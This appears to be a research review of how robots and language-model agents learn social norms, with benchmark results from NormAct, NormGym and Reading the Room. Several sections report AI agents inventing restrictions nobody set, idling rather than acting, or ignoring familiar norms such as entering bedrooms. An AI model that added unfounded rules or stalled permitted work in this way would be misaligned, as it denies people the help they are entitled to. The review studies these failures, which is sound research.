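Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues (2017), in *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems*, asked adults what people may do in eight pictured scenes, including a library and a jogging path. Of the 56 actions that reached the top seven for a scene, only five did so for more than one scene. This overstates the difference between contexts, because people list what is typical of a place and leave out much that they would allow. When other adults judged specific actions, they accepted 97% of a scene's own top actions and 66% of the top actions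 from other scenes, although the latter figure was only 43% for the library.

The number of contexts grows quickly with the features a robot distinguishes. If it distinguishes five places, three times of day and four kinds of company, there are 60 contexts. With ten possible actions, it has to judge 600 pairs of action and context. If 200 observations fall at random among these pairs, about 72% of the pairs will have no observations. The robot needs a way to represent having no evidence and a way to use evidence from one context in another.

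### Keeping ignorance apart from disagreement

A robot that gives talking a 50% chance of being permitted may have no evidence, or may have found that half the community allows it. Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle (2017), in *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, separate these cases by attaching an interval to each norm. The lower end (belief) is the support for the norm, and the upper end (plausibility) is 1 minus the support against it. The width of the interval is the weight that the evidence has not yet assigned to either side. The method comes from Dempster-Shafer theory, which combines uncertain evidence without requiring a prior.

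For each new piece of evidence $d$ about norm $N$, the robot mixes its old interval with what $d$ implies:

$$\text{Bel}_{\text{new}} = p_1\,\text{Bel}_{\text{old}} + p_2\,\text{Bel}(N \mid d), \qquad \text{Pl}_{\text{new}} = p_1\,\text{Pl}_{\text{old}} + p_2\,\text{Pl}(N \mid d)$$

The weights $p_1$ and $p_2$ add up to 1. If a person clearly says that talking is permitted, both terms for the new evidence equal 1, and if the person clearly says it isn't, both equal 0. Suppose $p_2$ is 0.2 and the robot starts with no evidence, so its interval is [0, 1]. After one yes, belief is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, and plausibility is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.

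| Answers about talking | Interval for "permitted" |
|---|---|
| None | [0, 1] |
| One yes | [0.20, 1.00] |
| One yes, then one no | [0.16, 0.80] |
| Ten yeses | [0.89, 1.00] |
| Ten answers, alternating yes and no | [0.40, 0.50] |

The last two intervals are equally narrow because the robot heard from ten people in both cases. The intervals have different positions because the people disagreed in one case.

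Sarathy and colleagues tested the method on survey answers about a library and a boardroom. The simulated agent started in the library and moved into the boardroom. Everyone surveyed said reading was permitted in the library, and the agent's interval for it was [0.63, 1.00]. Only 42% said talking was permitted there, and its interval was [0.27, 0.64]. The agent had no answers about drinking in the library, so that interval stayed at [0, 1]. All the intervals it learned from data were 0.36 to 0.38 wide, whether or not people agreed.

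A second agent was unsure which room it was in near the boardroom door, so it counted what it learned there towards both the boardroom and the library. Because talking is fine in a boardroom, the agent overestimated how acceptable it was in the library. Its interval for talking there was [0.57, 0.78], well above the 42% who allowed it. The second agent had also counted more evidence than the first, so its interval was narrower, and it was more confident despite being less accurate.

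This shows that the width can't be read as a margin of error. It depends on the chosen weights and the number of answers, and a narrow interval can miss the true level of approval. A Bayesian learner could also separate ignorance from disagreement by keeping a probability distribution over the share of people who approve. With a uniform prior, its 95% interval after five yeses and five noes would run from about 0.23 to 0.77, which seems a more sensible amount of doubt.

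The designers supplied the two contexts, six actions for each, and how sure each agent was of its location. The companion paper, which ran the same algorithm on the library and the jogging path, used answers from 30 people per context. Sarathy and colleagues intend the robot to learn by watching people and to count each person who talks as evidence that talking is permitted. The tests used survey answers instead, so they did not include observations of people breaking the rule.

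### Learning who owns what

A robot can see that it is in a library, but it can't see who owns each of two identical mugs. *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (Tan, Brawer and Scassellati, 2019) describes a robot that learns who owns what together with the rules that depend on ownership. It stores general rules, what it may or may not do with particular objects, and the probability that each person owns each object. If the robot is 75% sure that Alexis owns a wallet and has a rule against throwing away owned objects, the rule applies to the wallet with a strength of 0.75. The robot won't throw the wallet away if that strength exceeds a threshold set by its user.

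When a person stops a robot by saying "No, that's mine!", the robot learns that the person claims the object and that the action is forbidden on it. It also gets a hint about a general rule. To learn a rule from judgements about individual objects, the robot starts by assuming that the action is forbidden on every object. It then narrows the rule by adding conditions, such as an object's colour or owner, until the rule forbids as few permitted objects as possible.

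If someone states a rule directly, the robot may narrow it to fit earlier verdicts but won't widen it. "Don't touch my stuff" may mean "don't touch my stuff while I'm using it", but it almost never means "don't touch anybody's stuff".

The robot can also infer who owns an object from being told what it may not do with it. Suppose it assigns a 40% probability to Alexis owning a mug and, independently, a 50% probability to Blake owning it. Its only rule forbids throwing away owned objects, so it expects a ban with probability 1 − 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.7. If someone then forbids it to throw the mug away, Bayes' rule raises the probability that Alexis owns it to 0.4/0.7, or 57%, and the probability that Blake does to 71%. If the mug was red and another rule already banned throwing away red objects, being forbidden to throw it away would not change either probability.

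An unexpected "no" could mean that the object has an owner or that the robot is missing a rule. The robot revises its rules only if more than 10% of the verdicts it has received conflict with them. When evidence is sparse, a conflict nearly always meets this condition for changing the rules, since even one among the first nine verdicts is 11%. Tan and colleagues would have preferred to infer rules and owners jointly, but they had no principled prior over rules.

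They tested rule learning in simulation with 20 coloured blocks, 15 of which belonged to three people who owned five each. One rule forbade throwing away any owned block, another forbade picking up a particular person's blocks, and a third forbade collecting red blocks.

| Blocks with a verdict | Accuracy, owners known | Accuracy, owners uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99.5% | 88.9% |
| 10 | 94.5% | 84.2% |
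| 5 | 78.7% | 76.1% |

Tan and colleagues compare these results with a robot that assumes everything is allowed, which scores 58.3%. A robot that gives the more common answer for each action, never throwing anything away but always picking up and collecting, would be harder to beat because it would score 75%. With five verdicts, the learned rules scored barely higher than that.

In another test, the robot had to throw away every block it was allowed to, and was corrected after each mistake. It made an average of 6.3 mistakes in 20 blocks, compared with 15 for a robot that assumed everything was allowed. A robot that threw nothing away would have made five mistakes, but it would have left all the allowed blocks in place.

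The designers wrote the vocabulary of colours, areas and owners, and assumed that the robot may do anything no rule forbids. Tan and colleagues also demonstrated the system on a real robot, which refused a new user's request to discard somebody else's object, then complied once the user claimed to own it. A robot in a shared office would need some reason to doubt such a claim.

### Reading norms from other agents' plans

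That robot learned only from what people told it about its own actions. In *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification* (Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2016), the learner watches other agents move around a network of 35 places and sees when somebody sanctions them. A candidate norm might forbid a place altogether or forbid entering it only straight after another place, so whether a move is allowed can depend on where the agent just was.

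The learner knows each agent's goal and every plan that could reach it. As in constraint inference, it compares the probability of the observed route with and without a norm. Suppose an agent has four equally likely routes and a candidate norm forbids one. The paper's rates for how often others notice and sanction violations then give the following likelihood ratios in favour of the norm.

| Observation | 1% of agents ignore norms | 30% of agents ignore norms |
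|---|---|---|
| Permitted route | 1.33 | 1.23 |
| Forbidden route, no sanction | 0.0002 | 0.006 |
| Forbidden route, then a sanction | 0.98 | 29 |

If almost everyone obeys norms, seeing an agent take the forbidden route is such strong evidence against the norm that a sanction only cancels it out. When violations are common, taking that route is much weaker evidence against the norm, so a sanction becomes strong evidence for it. This may explain why sanctions helped more in the experiments with frequent violations.

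Cranefield and colleagues measured how well the learner's plans complied with the real norms. When agents ignored norms 1% of the time, the learner's plans included 86% of all compliant plans after five observations and 96% after 20. But only 65% of the plans it chose after 20 observations complied. Two earlier methods did much worse because they inferred so many restrictions that they ruled out nearly every permitted plan.

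The scenario contained only seven norms, but the learner obeyed about 18 of the norms it ranked as most probable, including any that it rated less probable than having no norms. Despite this caution, it violated some norms, presumably because they were missing from its list. The designers had also supplied the plans, the form of the norms, and the rates of compliance and sanctioning, all of which a robot in an office would have to estimate.

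### What newer robots work from

Newer systems take images as input, so designers no longer have to describe every context in symbols. *Mind the Context* (Karpinski, Dogan and colleagues, 2026) uses a network to score nine actions, such as vacuuming, serving drinks or starting a conversation, by how appropriate they would be in a pictured room. For example, a crowd may welcome a robot serving drinks in a living room but not in a meeting room.

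The system makes two copies of each picture. One hides the people, along with some randomly chosen areas so that the gaps don't reveal where people stood. The other shows only the people, against a blank background. A separate network processes each copy, and a final layer combines the results. The robot can then apply what it has learned about groups of people to a new room without carrying over how the old room looked.

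The robot learns six indoor settings one after another, and practises on stored examples from earlier settings so it doesn't forget them. Karpinski and colleagues report that this outperformed several existing methods. But the method needs far more data than a human newcomer gets. The experiments used 1,000 computer-generated scenes of a home and 200 of each of five office spaces, all rated by people.

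Robots controlled by vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input, can instead receive a local rule as a sentence. *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested such models in a simulated household. In one set of 100 episodes, a family celebrates Seollal, the Korean Lunar New Year, and the robot is told the household's rules. The two best models passed 87% of these episodes.

Kim and colleagues reversed the rules in 11 episodes, for example by having the robot serve children before elders, to check whether the models were relying on prior knowledge of the holiday. Seven models had passed 57 of these tests under the original rules, and they passed 56 of those 57 under the reversed rules. The models could therefore follow an unfamiliar local rule once someone stated it. But people seldom state their rules, so a robot also needs to detect when an unstated rule applies.

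### Ignoring a familiar norm

In *NormAct*, Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this with rules that the models should already know. The benchmark has 550 simulated scenes, 50 for each of 11 everyday tasks. In every scene, the robot can reach its goal with or without breaking a norm. For instance, to reach a bin across the road, it can use a crossing or walk through the traffic lanes. The model sees the scene from the robot's position and chooses a sequence of actions. The scoring ignores anything the model writes about being polite.

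Each of three models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro) was tested on every scene with no guidance, with a general reminder such as "Please follow traffic rules", and with the specific rule, giving 1,650 trials at each level of guidance.

| Guidance | Followed the norm | Followed the norm and reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.7% | 20.3% |
| General reminder | 43.9% | 34.5% |
| Specific rule | 63.8% | 50.6% |

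Without guidance, the models reached the goal in 67.4% of the 1,650 trials, including 779 in which they broke the norm. A reminder that didn't mention the rule raised compliance considerably, so the models must often have known the rule but failed to use it. This was clear in some tasks. Models avoided entering a bedroom without permission in 0.7% of trials with no guidance and 71.3% with the specific rule. They respected other people's belongings in 56% of trials with no guidance and 100% with the rule.

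With the specific rule, 36% of trials were still non-compliant, and for queueing the rule worked slightly worse than the general reminder. Zhao and colleagues classified the failures and found that as guidance increased, fewer came from missing the norm and more came from sacrificing either the norm or the goal. A model can therefore know which rule applies and still fail to fit it into a plan.

Some of the lowest scores may partly reflect how the episodes end. Without guidance, no model returned a mop after cleaning or washed a plate after eating, and the models turned off a running tap in only 21% of trials. These duties come after the stated goal, and an episode stops as soon as the model judges its task complete. A model that treats "take a mop and clean the floor" as the whole job will fail even if it would have put the mop away when asked to tidy up.

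Zhao and colleagues also gave Gemini 3 Pro other kinds of help.

| Help given to Gemini 3 Pro | Followed the norm |
|---|---|
| None | 21.6% |
| Five general norms retrieved from a database | 24.5% |
| Cue from a small model that had seen the scene | 50.2% |
| Written description of the relevant objects | 67.1% |
| Specific rule | 70.4% |

A description such as "a marked zebra crossing is visible" helped almost as much as stating the rule, while general norms hardly helped at all. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model's main difficulty is identifying the relevant evidence in what it sees. That is probably right, but some of the descriptions also contained hints. The bedroom description told the model to consider whether it should enter, and mentioning a crossing at all suggests that it matters. A fairer comparison would describe irrelevant objects in the same detail. The retrieved norms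 may also have matched the scenes poorly, since nobody checked their relevance separately.

NormAct's scenes are synthetic and its tasks short, and newer models have since replaced all three that it tested.

### Missing a norm or never having learned it

A robot that cuts into an ordinary queue needs a different remedy from one that breaks a community's private rule, though the two errors may look alike. The first robot has a high prior for the rule but fails to recognise that the context applies, so it needs a better way to find the relevant evidence in a scene. The second may have noticed everything in the room and still lack the one observation that would reveal the rule, so it needs a learning method like those described in earlier sections. NormAct measures the ability to find relevant evidence in a scene. Li and colleagues test the ability to learn unfamiliar rules in NormGym, using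 50 arbitrary norms that a model can't have learned from its training text.

A model may break a norm because it never learned it or because it failed to apply it. Stating the rule corrects both failures, so it can't show which one occurred. To find out, researchers could ask a separate copy of the model what people would object to in the scene. If the copy's answer includes the rule that the model broke, the model learned the norm but failed to apply it. If the answer omits the rule even when researchers point out the relevant objects, the model probably never learned it.

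### When to ask and when to hold back

A robot can avoid some mistakes by asking, but a robot that asks about everything is a nuisance. Suppose it finds an old mug and gives probability $p$ to a rule against throwing it away. Wrongly throwing it away has a loss of 20, and wrongly leaving it has a loss of 1. Asking has a loss of 0.5 and tells the robot whether the rule exists. The expected loss is $20p$ for throwing the mug away and $1-p$ for leaving it, so the robot should ask if $p$ is between 2.5% and 50%, throw the mug away if $p$ is lower, and leave it if $p$ is higher. If the robot is only deciding whether to move the mug to another table, and a mistake has a loss of 1 either way, asking never has a lower expected loss than making the better guess.

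A single threshold for obeying rules, like the one in Tan and colleagues' robot, treats both cases alike. The threshold should depend on how much harm a mistake would do and whether anybody can undo it.

Belief intervals can help a robot decide what to ask. If its interval for talking is [0, 1], almost any informed answer about the local rule will help. If the interval is [0.40, 0.50], the robot already has evidence that people disagree, and one more opinion will hardly change the interval. Asking the people at the next table whether they mind would be more useful.

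Current models seem fairly good at handling visibly unclear requests. In LUDIUS, the robot had to decide whether to act, wait or ask in such episodes, and the best model from each of six developers passed about 88% of them on average. The NormAct results suggest that when a robot fails to ask, it will more often be because it hasn't noticed any reason to.

When nobody is available to ask, a robot can obey rules that might apply, as Cranefield and colleagues' learner did. This works best for prohibitions, where the usual result is a longer route or an unfinished job. It works badly for duties, because doing nothing can also break a rule, such as one to turn off a running tap. Refusing a request is not always safe either. In one LUDIUS episode, a young child mistakes a cup of wine for juice and asks the robot for it. A robot that only refuses fails the test, because the child can still reach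 the cup.

### Carrying a norm to a similar place

A robot entering a museum's reading room for the first time has no observations of that room, but it may know about libraries. Let $b$ be its belief that the library has a rule, $s$ the chance that the new place shares the library's rule, and $b_0$ its belief if the library is irrelevant. Then its starting belief for the new place is

$$s\,b + (1-s)\,b_0$$

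Suppose $b$ is 0.95 for a rule of silence and $b_0$ is 0.1. If the robot gives the reading room an 80% chance of sharing the library's rule, its prior belief that the rule applies there is 0.78. If it gives a café a 10% chance, its prior is about 0.19. Seeing a few people chat without anyone objecting should lower either prior.

The robot could estimate $s$ from how often other rules have matched between two places, which makes $s$ a kind of overhypothesis. In the survey of everyday scenes, adults accepted about two-thirds of the permissions borrowed from elsewhere, which gives a rough starting point for permissions. But the rate was lower for libraries, which suggests that a robot should be slower to carry permissions into some places than others. Sarathy and colleagues' confused agent also carried evidence between rooms, but because it didn't know where it was, the amount it carried didn't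 depend on how similar the rooms were.

A robot that copies the whole context can also copy a condition that didn't matter, because a verdict may not show which condition did, as with the bicycle in the courtyard. If every object the robot was told to leave alone was both red and Xuan's, it should next ask about a red object that belongs to nobody.

*The Social Context of Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) treats accurate prediction in new social contexts as the standard for generalisation. Recent robot studies provide little direct evidence of such generalisation. Karpinski and colleagues aim for reliable judgments in rooms the robot has already encountered, and Kim and colleagues say that varying one family's rules doesn't establish generalisation to other households. A stricter test would withhold all labels from one room, record the robot's judgments when it first enters, and count how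 many corrections it needs before it behaves as well there as in familiar rooms.

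## Testing language-model agents on unfamiliar norms

A language model that keeps quiet in a simulated library may just be recalling a familiar rule from its training text. Researchers therefore invent norms to test whether a model can learn from the people it interacts with. They use the term normative competence for the ability to work out from interaction which norms a community enforces and then act on them.

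Invented norms make the test fairer but less natural. People can learn a real rule from one or two events partly because they have good priors, but nobody has a prior that favours an invented rule such as queueing in a zigzag away from a counter. These tests therefore measure how well a model uses evidence more than how quickly it would learn an ordinary rule.

### A café with a hidden rule

In NormGym, Li and colleagues place a newcomer in a café drawn as a grid, with five to nine other agents. The newcomer has two goals, such as taking a seat and then leaving by a particular door. At each step it receives a picture and a text description, then moves one square or waits. If any agent breaks the café's norm, a red cross marks that agent for one step. At least one of the others ignores the norm, so the newcomer has violations to learn from.

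The 50 norms belong to four families. Access norms restrict which places agents may use, such as a rule that nobody may leave by the bottom door. Procedure norms restrict how or when agents act, such as a rule that they may move only on even-numbered turns. Coordination norms fix the shape of a queue. Allocation norms govern shared resources, for example by assigning each shirt colour its own exit.

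The model writes down its best guess at the norm after every step. After 200 steps the guess is fixed, and the model uses it in three new episodes in the café and three in another building, such as a bank. The shortest route to the goals always breaks the norm. An episode counts as a success only if the newcomer reaches both goals without violating the norm.

| Success rate | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All, café | All, other buildings |
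|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4% | 48.5% | 66.7% | 30.3% | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4% | 45.5% | 20.8% | 48.5% | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1% | 0% | 37.5% | 15.2% | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| Sol, told the norm | 100% | 84.8% | 91.7% | 84.8% | 90.7% | 88.7% |

The last row shows that Sol's main difficulty was learning the norms rather than obeying them. If Sol follows a norm it has learned as reliably as one it has been told, it learned about 49% of the norms overall (44.0/90.7), but only about 23% of the queue shapes. Telling Sol the norm also raised the share of goals it reached from 86.3% to 99.7%, so wrong guesses about the norms may have kept it away from places it needed to go.

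The ranking of the models is less certain. Each model made one 200-step visit per norm, and every test episode for that norm depended on the same final guess. The 150 café episodes are therefore equivalent to between 50 and 150 independent results, so the 95% margin of error on Opus's score is between 8 and 14 percentage points. Its 11-point lead over Sol could be due to chance. Developers have since released newer models, so the scores don't show the limit of what current systems can do.

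Four smaller open models succeeded in at most 3.3% of café episodes, but they reached only 3% to 50% of their goals, so their scores are weak evidence of how well they handle norms. Li and colleagues also trained networks by reinforcement learning, giving them a million steps for each norm, 5,000 times as many as the language models had. The better network succeeded 12.7% of the time. With no penalties for violations or collisions, the networks reached nearly all their goals in the café but usually broke the norm. With penalties, they spent about 55% of their steps waiting, and in a fifth of episodes they did nothing but wait.

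### What the human score shows

Li and colleagues report a human success rate of 88.0% in the café, but this counts only the best performance on each norm, not the average. They gave each of 50 adults two norms from a set of 25, so each norm was attempted about four times. If every participant had a 41% chance of succeeding on any norm, at least one of four would succeed 88% of the time.

The figure therefore shows, as intended, that people can learn most of these norms in 200 steps, but not that a typical person would beat Opus. No children took part, so the results can't be compared with how quickly three-year-olds seem to infer rules.

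The 200 steps may not have contained enough evidence to identify the norms that no participant mastered. A Bayesian learner given the list of 50 norms would be a useful benchmark, because it would show how often the evidence is enough to identify the right one. The published baselines include a planner that already knows the norm, but no such learner.

### Learning from other people's mistakes

The models' guesses improved quickly over the first 50 steps and then mostly stopped improving, although the models kept breaking norms and receiving crosses. Guesses improved most after a model broke a norm itself, less after it saw others break one, and hardly at all after it saw others comply.

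In one episode, Sol concluded that agents must not move within six squares of anyone from another group. Between steps 40 and 96, other agents made 173 such moves without a cross. Sol kept its rule until one of its own moves drew a penalty. After 173 unpunished moves, even a learner who thought only one violation in twenty drew a penalty should have cut the odds in favour of Sol's rule by a factor of about 7,000.

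The difference between a model's own violations and other agents' violations may come partly from the design of its memory. The model's text input records its own penalties, including up to five older ones. Other agents' penalties appear only as red crosses in the current picture, so a model that misses a cross can't find it later. Recording both kinds of penalty in the memory would test this explanation. But poor memory for crosses can't fully explain the 173 moves, because those moves produced no crosses and the text gave the agents' positions.

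Li and colleagues used Sol to judge whether each guess matched the norm. Human raters who checked 300 of these judgments agreed or strongly agreed with 70%, but they had already seen Sol's rating and its reasons, which may have swayed them. People who did the café task said they relied mainly on watching others, or on a combination of watching others and their own violations. They reported this afterwards, so it doesn't measure how their beliefs changed.

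The newcomer should be able to learn quite a lot from compliance in this café. Most of the other agents run a planner that looks for the most efficient route that breaks no norms, which is close to what constraint inference assumes about its demonstrators. An agent that walks past the nearest door to use another one gives the newcomer evidence of a norm without breaking it. But the newcomer doesn't know the other agents' goals, so it would have to infer those too.

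### Extra rules in the models' guesses

A final guess often contained several rules. Of the rules Opus stated, 43% had no basis in the norm and another 29% repeated its instructions. When the norm required a queue that bent left, Opus described the queue correctly but added rules about an exit route and several areas to avoid. The Bayesian learner in the orchard also accepted more false norms than real ones.

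Following a doubtful rule can be sensible in this café. The newcomer loses 20 points for a violation and 0.1 for each step, so a ten-step detour is worthwhile whenever the rule has more than a 5% chance of being real. The success rate ignores route length, so it doesn't penalise this caution. False rules would do more harm if the newcomer had to enforce them. Normative competence is supposed to include sanctioning violations as well as avoiding them, but newcomers in NormGym can't sanction anybody.

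Li and colleagues tested whether Sol was merely imitating the other agents. They took eight norms on which it had scored 100% and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every move. Sol still scored 100% on six. Both failures involved forbidden doors, and in one, Sol took the pauses as evidence of rules about queueing and right of way. Because the researchers chose norms with perfect scores, Sol's results would probably have dropped somewhat on a second run even without the habit.

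### Training on some norms and testing on others

Li and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. They trained it separately on each family, so every test norm was a new variant of a kind of rule in its training data.

| Training task | Accuracy on that task, before | Accuracy on that task, after | Success with new norms in the café |
|---|---|---|---|
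| Pick the norm from a list | 16.6% | 47.0% | 3.9% |
| Choose a permitted action | 26.0% | 55.7% | 2.0% |
| Judge whether another agent's move breaks the norm | 53.4% | 79.9% | 0% |
| Choose actions and judge moves | 39.7% | 70.2% | 13.7% |

The untrained model never succeeded in the café. After training, the success rate was 13.7%, or seven of 51 episodes (three for each of 17 norms). Some of that gain probably came from better navigation, since the share of goals reached rose from 23.5% to 44.1%. The trained models still hardly changed their guesses about the norm after watching others. They had learned to answer a question about a single moment in the café when given the history, but this did not carry over to forming and revising a guess over 200 steps. A larger model might transfer more, but these experiments did not include one.

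### A debate with a condition for entry

*Reading the Room* tests the same ability in conversation. Two background agents running GPT-5 nano discuss difficult multiple-choice questions, and a newcomer tries to join them. The community enforces one of 48 norms about messages, such as including a lightning-bolt emoji or writing "velmish" in place of "a". If the newcomer's last message broke the norm, the others reply only "No response", so the newcomer misses reasoning that would have improved its answers. The newcomer mostly watches at first and takes part more often over the 50 questions.

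A refusal is harder to interpret than a red cross on a single move, because it applies to a whole message and any word, symbol or paragraph break in that message could be the problem.

A newcomer with only a record of its last ten debates largely failed to follow the norms, even when it ran on a Claude Sonnet model. The researchers conclude that models need a separate component for reasoning about norms, which they call a normative module. But the newcomer's instructions did not mention norms and only directed it to find constructive ways to restart the discussion if others wouldn't engage. The result shows that the models did not look for a hidden rule unprompted. Adding a sentence to the instructions saying that one existed might have helped without any new component.

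The newcomer is a small model, Gemma 3 4B. It drafts a message, and the module, which can run on a different model, edits the draft.

| Module | How it works |
|---|---|
| Direct Edit | Rewrites the draft to match patterns in past transcripts, without stating a rule |
| Infer + Edit | Summarises the rule in a sentence or two, then edits the draft to fit |
| Contrastive | Compares the community's messages with newcomer messages that met refusal, then states a rule |
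| Theory of Mind | Writes down its own guess and what each background agent seems to believe, then combines them |

Direct Edit, the simplest design, did best, following the norm 61% of the time on average. Infer + Edit's results depended heavily on the model, reaching 63% with Gemma 4 31B but only 12% with GPT-5 nano and 6% with Qwen3 8B. Averaged over the modules, Gemma 4 31B followed 69% of norms and the other two models about 35% each.

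Norms that needed one small insertion were the easiest, at 61%, while norms that required using a word an exact number of times averaged 17%. Counting errors may explain part of the difference, since a module can correctly infer that "true" must appear exactly twice and still use it the wrong number of times. Giving the module the norm, as Li and colleagues did with Sol, would separate counting errors from failures to infer the norm.

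Performance can differ even between rules of the same form. With Qwen3 8B, Direct Edit followed a norm of opening with "gramblix" 62% of the time but a norm of opening with "zorbax" only 1.6% of the time. A learner that had learned the idea of a required first word should do about equally well on both. Perhaps one invented word is easier for the model to reproduce, or perhaps an early mistake in the second case affected everything it saw afterwards. Repeated runs of both norms would help to distinguish these explanations.

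### Copying habits that nobody enforces

The researchers next gave individual background agents habits that the community did not enforce. The modules copied these too, and those that followed the true norm more often also tended to copy more habits. In one case the norm required only a lightning bolt, but the Theory of Mind module wrote that every message must contain a lightning bolt, a star, the word "side" and the word "velmish". The Contrastive and Theory of Mind modules, which take refusals into account, copied habits somewhat less than Infer + Edit did, but they still copied some.

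Agents often had the evidence they needed to drop a habit. If one agent always uses a star and the other never does, and the community keeps talking to both, stars can't be compulsory. A newcomer can't learn this from its own success. Once a message with both a lightning bolt and a star gets a proper reply, it could go on using both forever. Leaving out the star once would show whether it was required, at the risk of one refusal, but none of the four designs includes a step for trying this.

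Copying a star also takes up little space in a reply, so a newcomer who is unsure has good reason to do it. *Reading the Room* therefore includes an experiment in which copying takes up much more space. Replies had a limit of 200 words, and the background agents had habits such as opening with a fourteen-line sonnet or laying out at least twelve numbered steps. With nearly every module and model, the newcomer's accuracy and norm-following both fell steeply. With Gemma 4 31B, both fell by more than half.

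The researchers interpret the falls as a sign that the modules kept copying even when it put them at a disadvantage, because the falls were largest for the modules that had copied most before. That is plausible, but the long habits could also have made other patterns harder to notice, such as a lightning bolt in a transcript full of sonnets. Running the same habits without the word limit would show how much of the fall came from copying under the limit. Direct Edit's instructions tell the module to match the patterns in the transcripts, so a copied sonnet may only show that the module followed its instructions.

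### The comparison with children

*Reading the Room* contrasts the models with children, who copy unnecessary actions, but selectively. It cites a 2016 study by Keupp and colleagues, in which preschoolers copied fewer irrelevant actions when copying had a material cost. According to the paper, the models copy an action without first determining whether it is a norm.

Children have not been tested on the debate task, and it differs from over-imitation studies in ways that could affect the result. Children in those studies copy a short physical sequence without being told to. The models had to sort through long transcripts, and how much copying put them at a disadvantage depended on how many words it left for the answer.

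Copying also gets opposite interpretations in children and models. When a three-year-old copies a pointless step, many psychologists take this as a sign that the child has inferred a norm. A model that copies a star has also inferred a norm, according to its own written description. The model's inference is wrong, but the child's may be too. Sensitivity to cues would be a better basis for contrasting them, but the experiments with models vary only a few cues. A closer comparison would vary how many agents share a habit, whether they seem to do it on purpose and how much an agent loses by copying it, then make the same changes in a game that children can play.

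The newcomer's size is probably not the main reason for the copying, because the module makes the final decision on each message. Size matters more for accuracy, since the newcomer, a 4B model, has to answer the question. The modules also ran on fairly small models, and a stronger model might separate norms from habits better. But Opus invented restrictions in the café, which suggests that stronger models still have some version of the problem.

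The apparent conflict between these results and Sol's performance when the other agents in the café had an irrelevant habit may come from how the two tests are scored. A newcomer that obeyed the true norm would score 100% in the café even if it also copied the pauses, but in the debate it would count as over-imitating if it also copied the star. Counting Sol's unnecessary pauses in the café would show whether the results really differ.

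### Letting a probabilistic model weigh the guesses

The language models in both tests can state a hypothesis, but they are poor at lowering their confidence in it when the evidence goes against it. Bayesian learners weigh evidence consistently but need somebody to supply the hypotheses. A hybrid could use a language model to propose hypotheses and a Bayesian learner to weigh the evidence for them.

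*Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* uses a hybrid of this kind to model what people infer from its stories about sharing food. For each story, a language model first lists what the two characters could have done instead, usually two to four alternatives. It then rates how well each action $a$ meets the pair's goal, written $g(a)$, along with the action's effort and the personal vulnerability it involves. From there a fixed formula takes over:

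$$U(a) = w_v\,d\,g(a) - w_e\,\text{effort}(a) - w_d\,\text{risk}(a)\,(1-I)^{\gamma}$$

Here $d$ is how much the pair want the food and $I$ is their intimacy, from 0 to 1. The weights $w$ set how much each part matters, and $\gamma$ sets how quickly intimacy removes the discomfort of a risky action. The model turns utilities into action probabilities with the softmax rule and inverts these probabilities to infer $d$, $I$ or the effort involved.

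Suppose the pair can either bite from the same burrito, with a risk of 0.8, or fetch a knife, with a risk of 0.1 and an effort cost of 1. With $w_d = 4$ and $\gamma = 1$, new acquaintances ($I = 0.1$) share bites 18% of the time and close friends ($I = 0.9$) do so 67% of the time. Sharing bites is therefore evidence of close friendship, with a likelihood ratio of 3.7. If the knife is farther away and the effort cost rises to 3, the ratio drops to 1.5, because even acquaintances would rather share bites than walk that far.

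Across six experiments with 1,554 US adults, people's judgments followed this pattern. When participants inferred relationships from food stories, the model's predictions for stories not used to fit it correlated at 0.987 with their average changes in belief. Weights fitted to the food stories also predicted judgments about sharing a hairbrush or telling a secret, with a correlation of 0.977. As with the tray and littering models, high correlations between averages are easier to get than they seem. The simpler models used for comparison also lacked variables that some of the judgments required, and the researchers added one adjustment after seeing the original model's errors. Still, the language model's lists and ratings were good enough for the inference to work in everyday situations that nobody had coded by hand.

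In a norm learner of this kind, the language model would read a transcript, propose rules, and mark which past messages complied with each one. A probabilistic model would then estimate how likely each rule is. Suppose the community answers 95% of acceptable messages and 5% of unacceptable ones, and the learner starts at even odds that stars are required. Each answered message without a star divides those odds by 19, so two of them reduce the probability to about 0.3%. A rule requiring a lightning bolt would remain plausible if every answered message contained one.

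Asking a language model to state its confidence does not replace this calculation. In a test on six norms, adding confidence scores to the Theory of Mind module, which ran on Qwen3 8B, raised norm-following only from 20.0% to 20.9%. The scores went into later prompts as text, and no rule determined how far a counterexample should lower them.

A hybrid would still depend on the language model to propose the true rule and to judge correctly which messages comply. The language model might propose only the kinds of rule that are common in its training text, which is the problem that invented norms were supposed to expose. Researchers could test this in NormGym by having Sol list candidate rules, letting a Bayesian model choose among them, and giving Sol the chosen rule before the test episodes. They could then add the true norm to the list and repeat the test. If success rose sharply only after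 the addition, Sol's main difficulty would be proposing the right rule. If it rose without the addition, the difficulty would be weighing the evidence.
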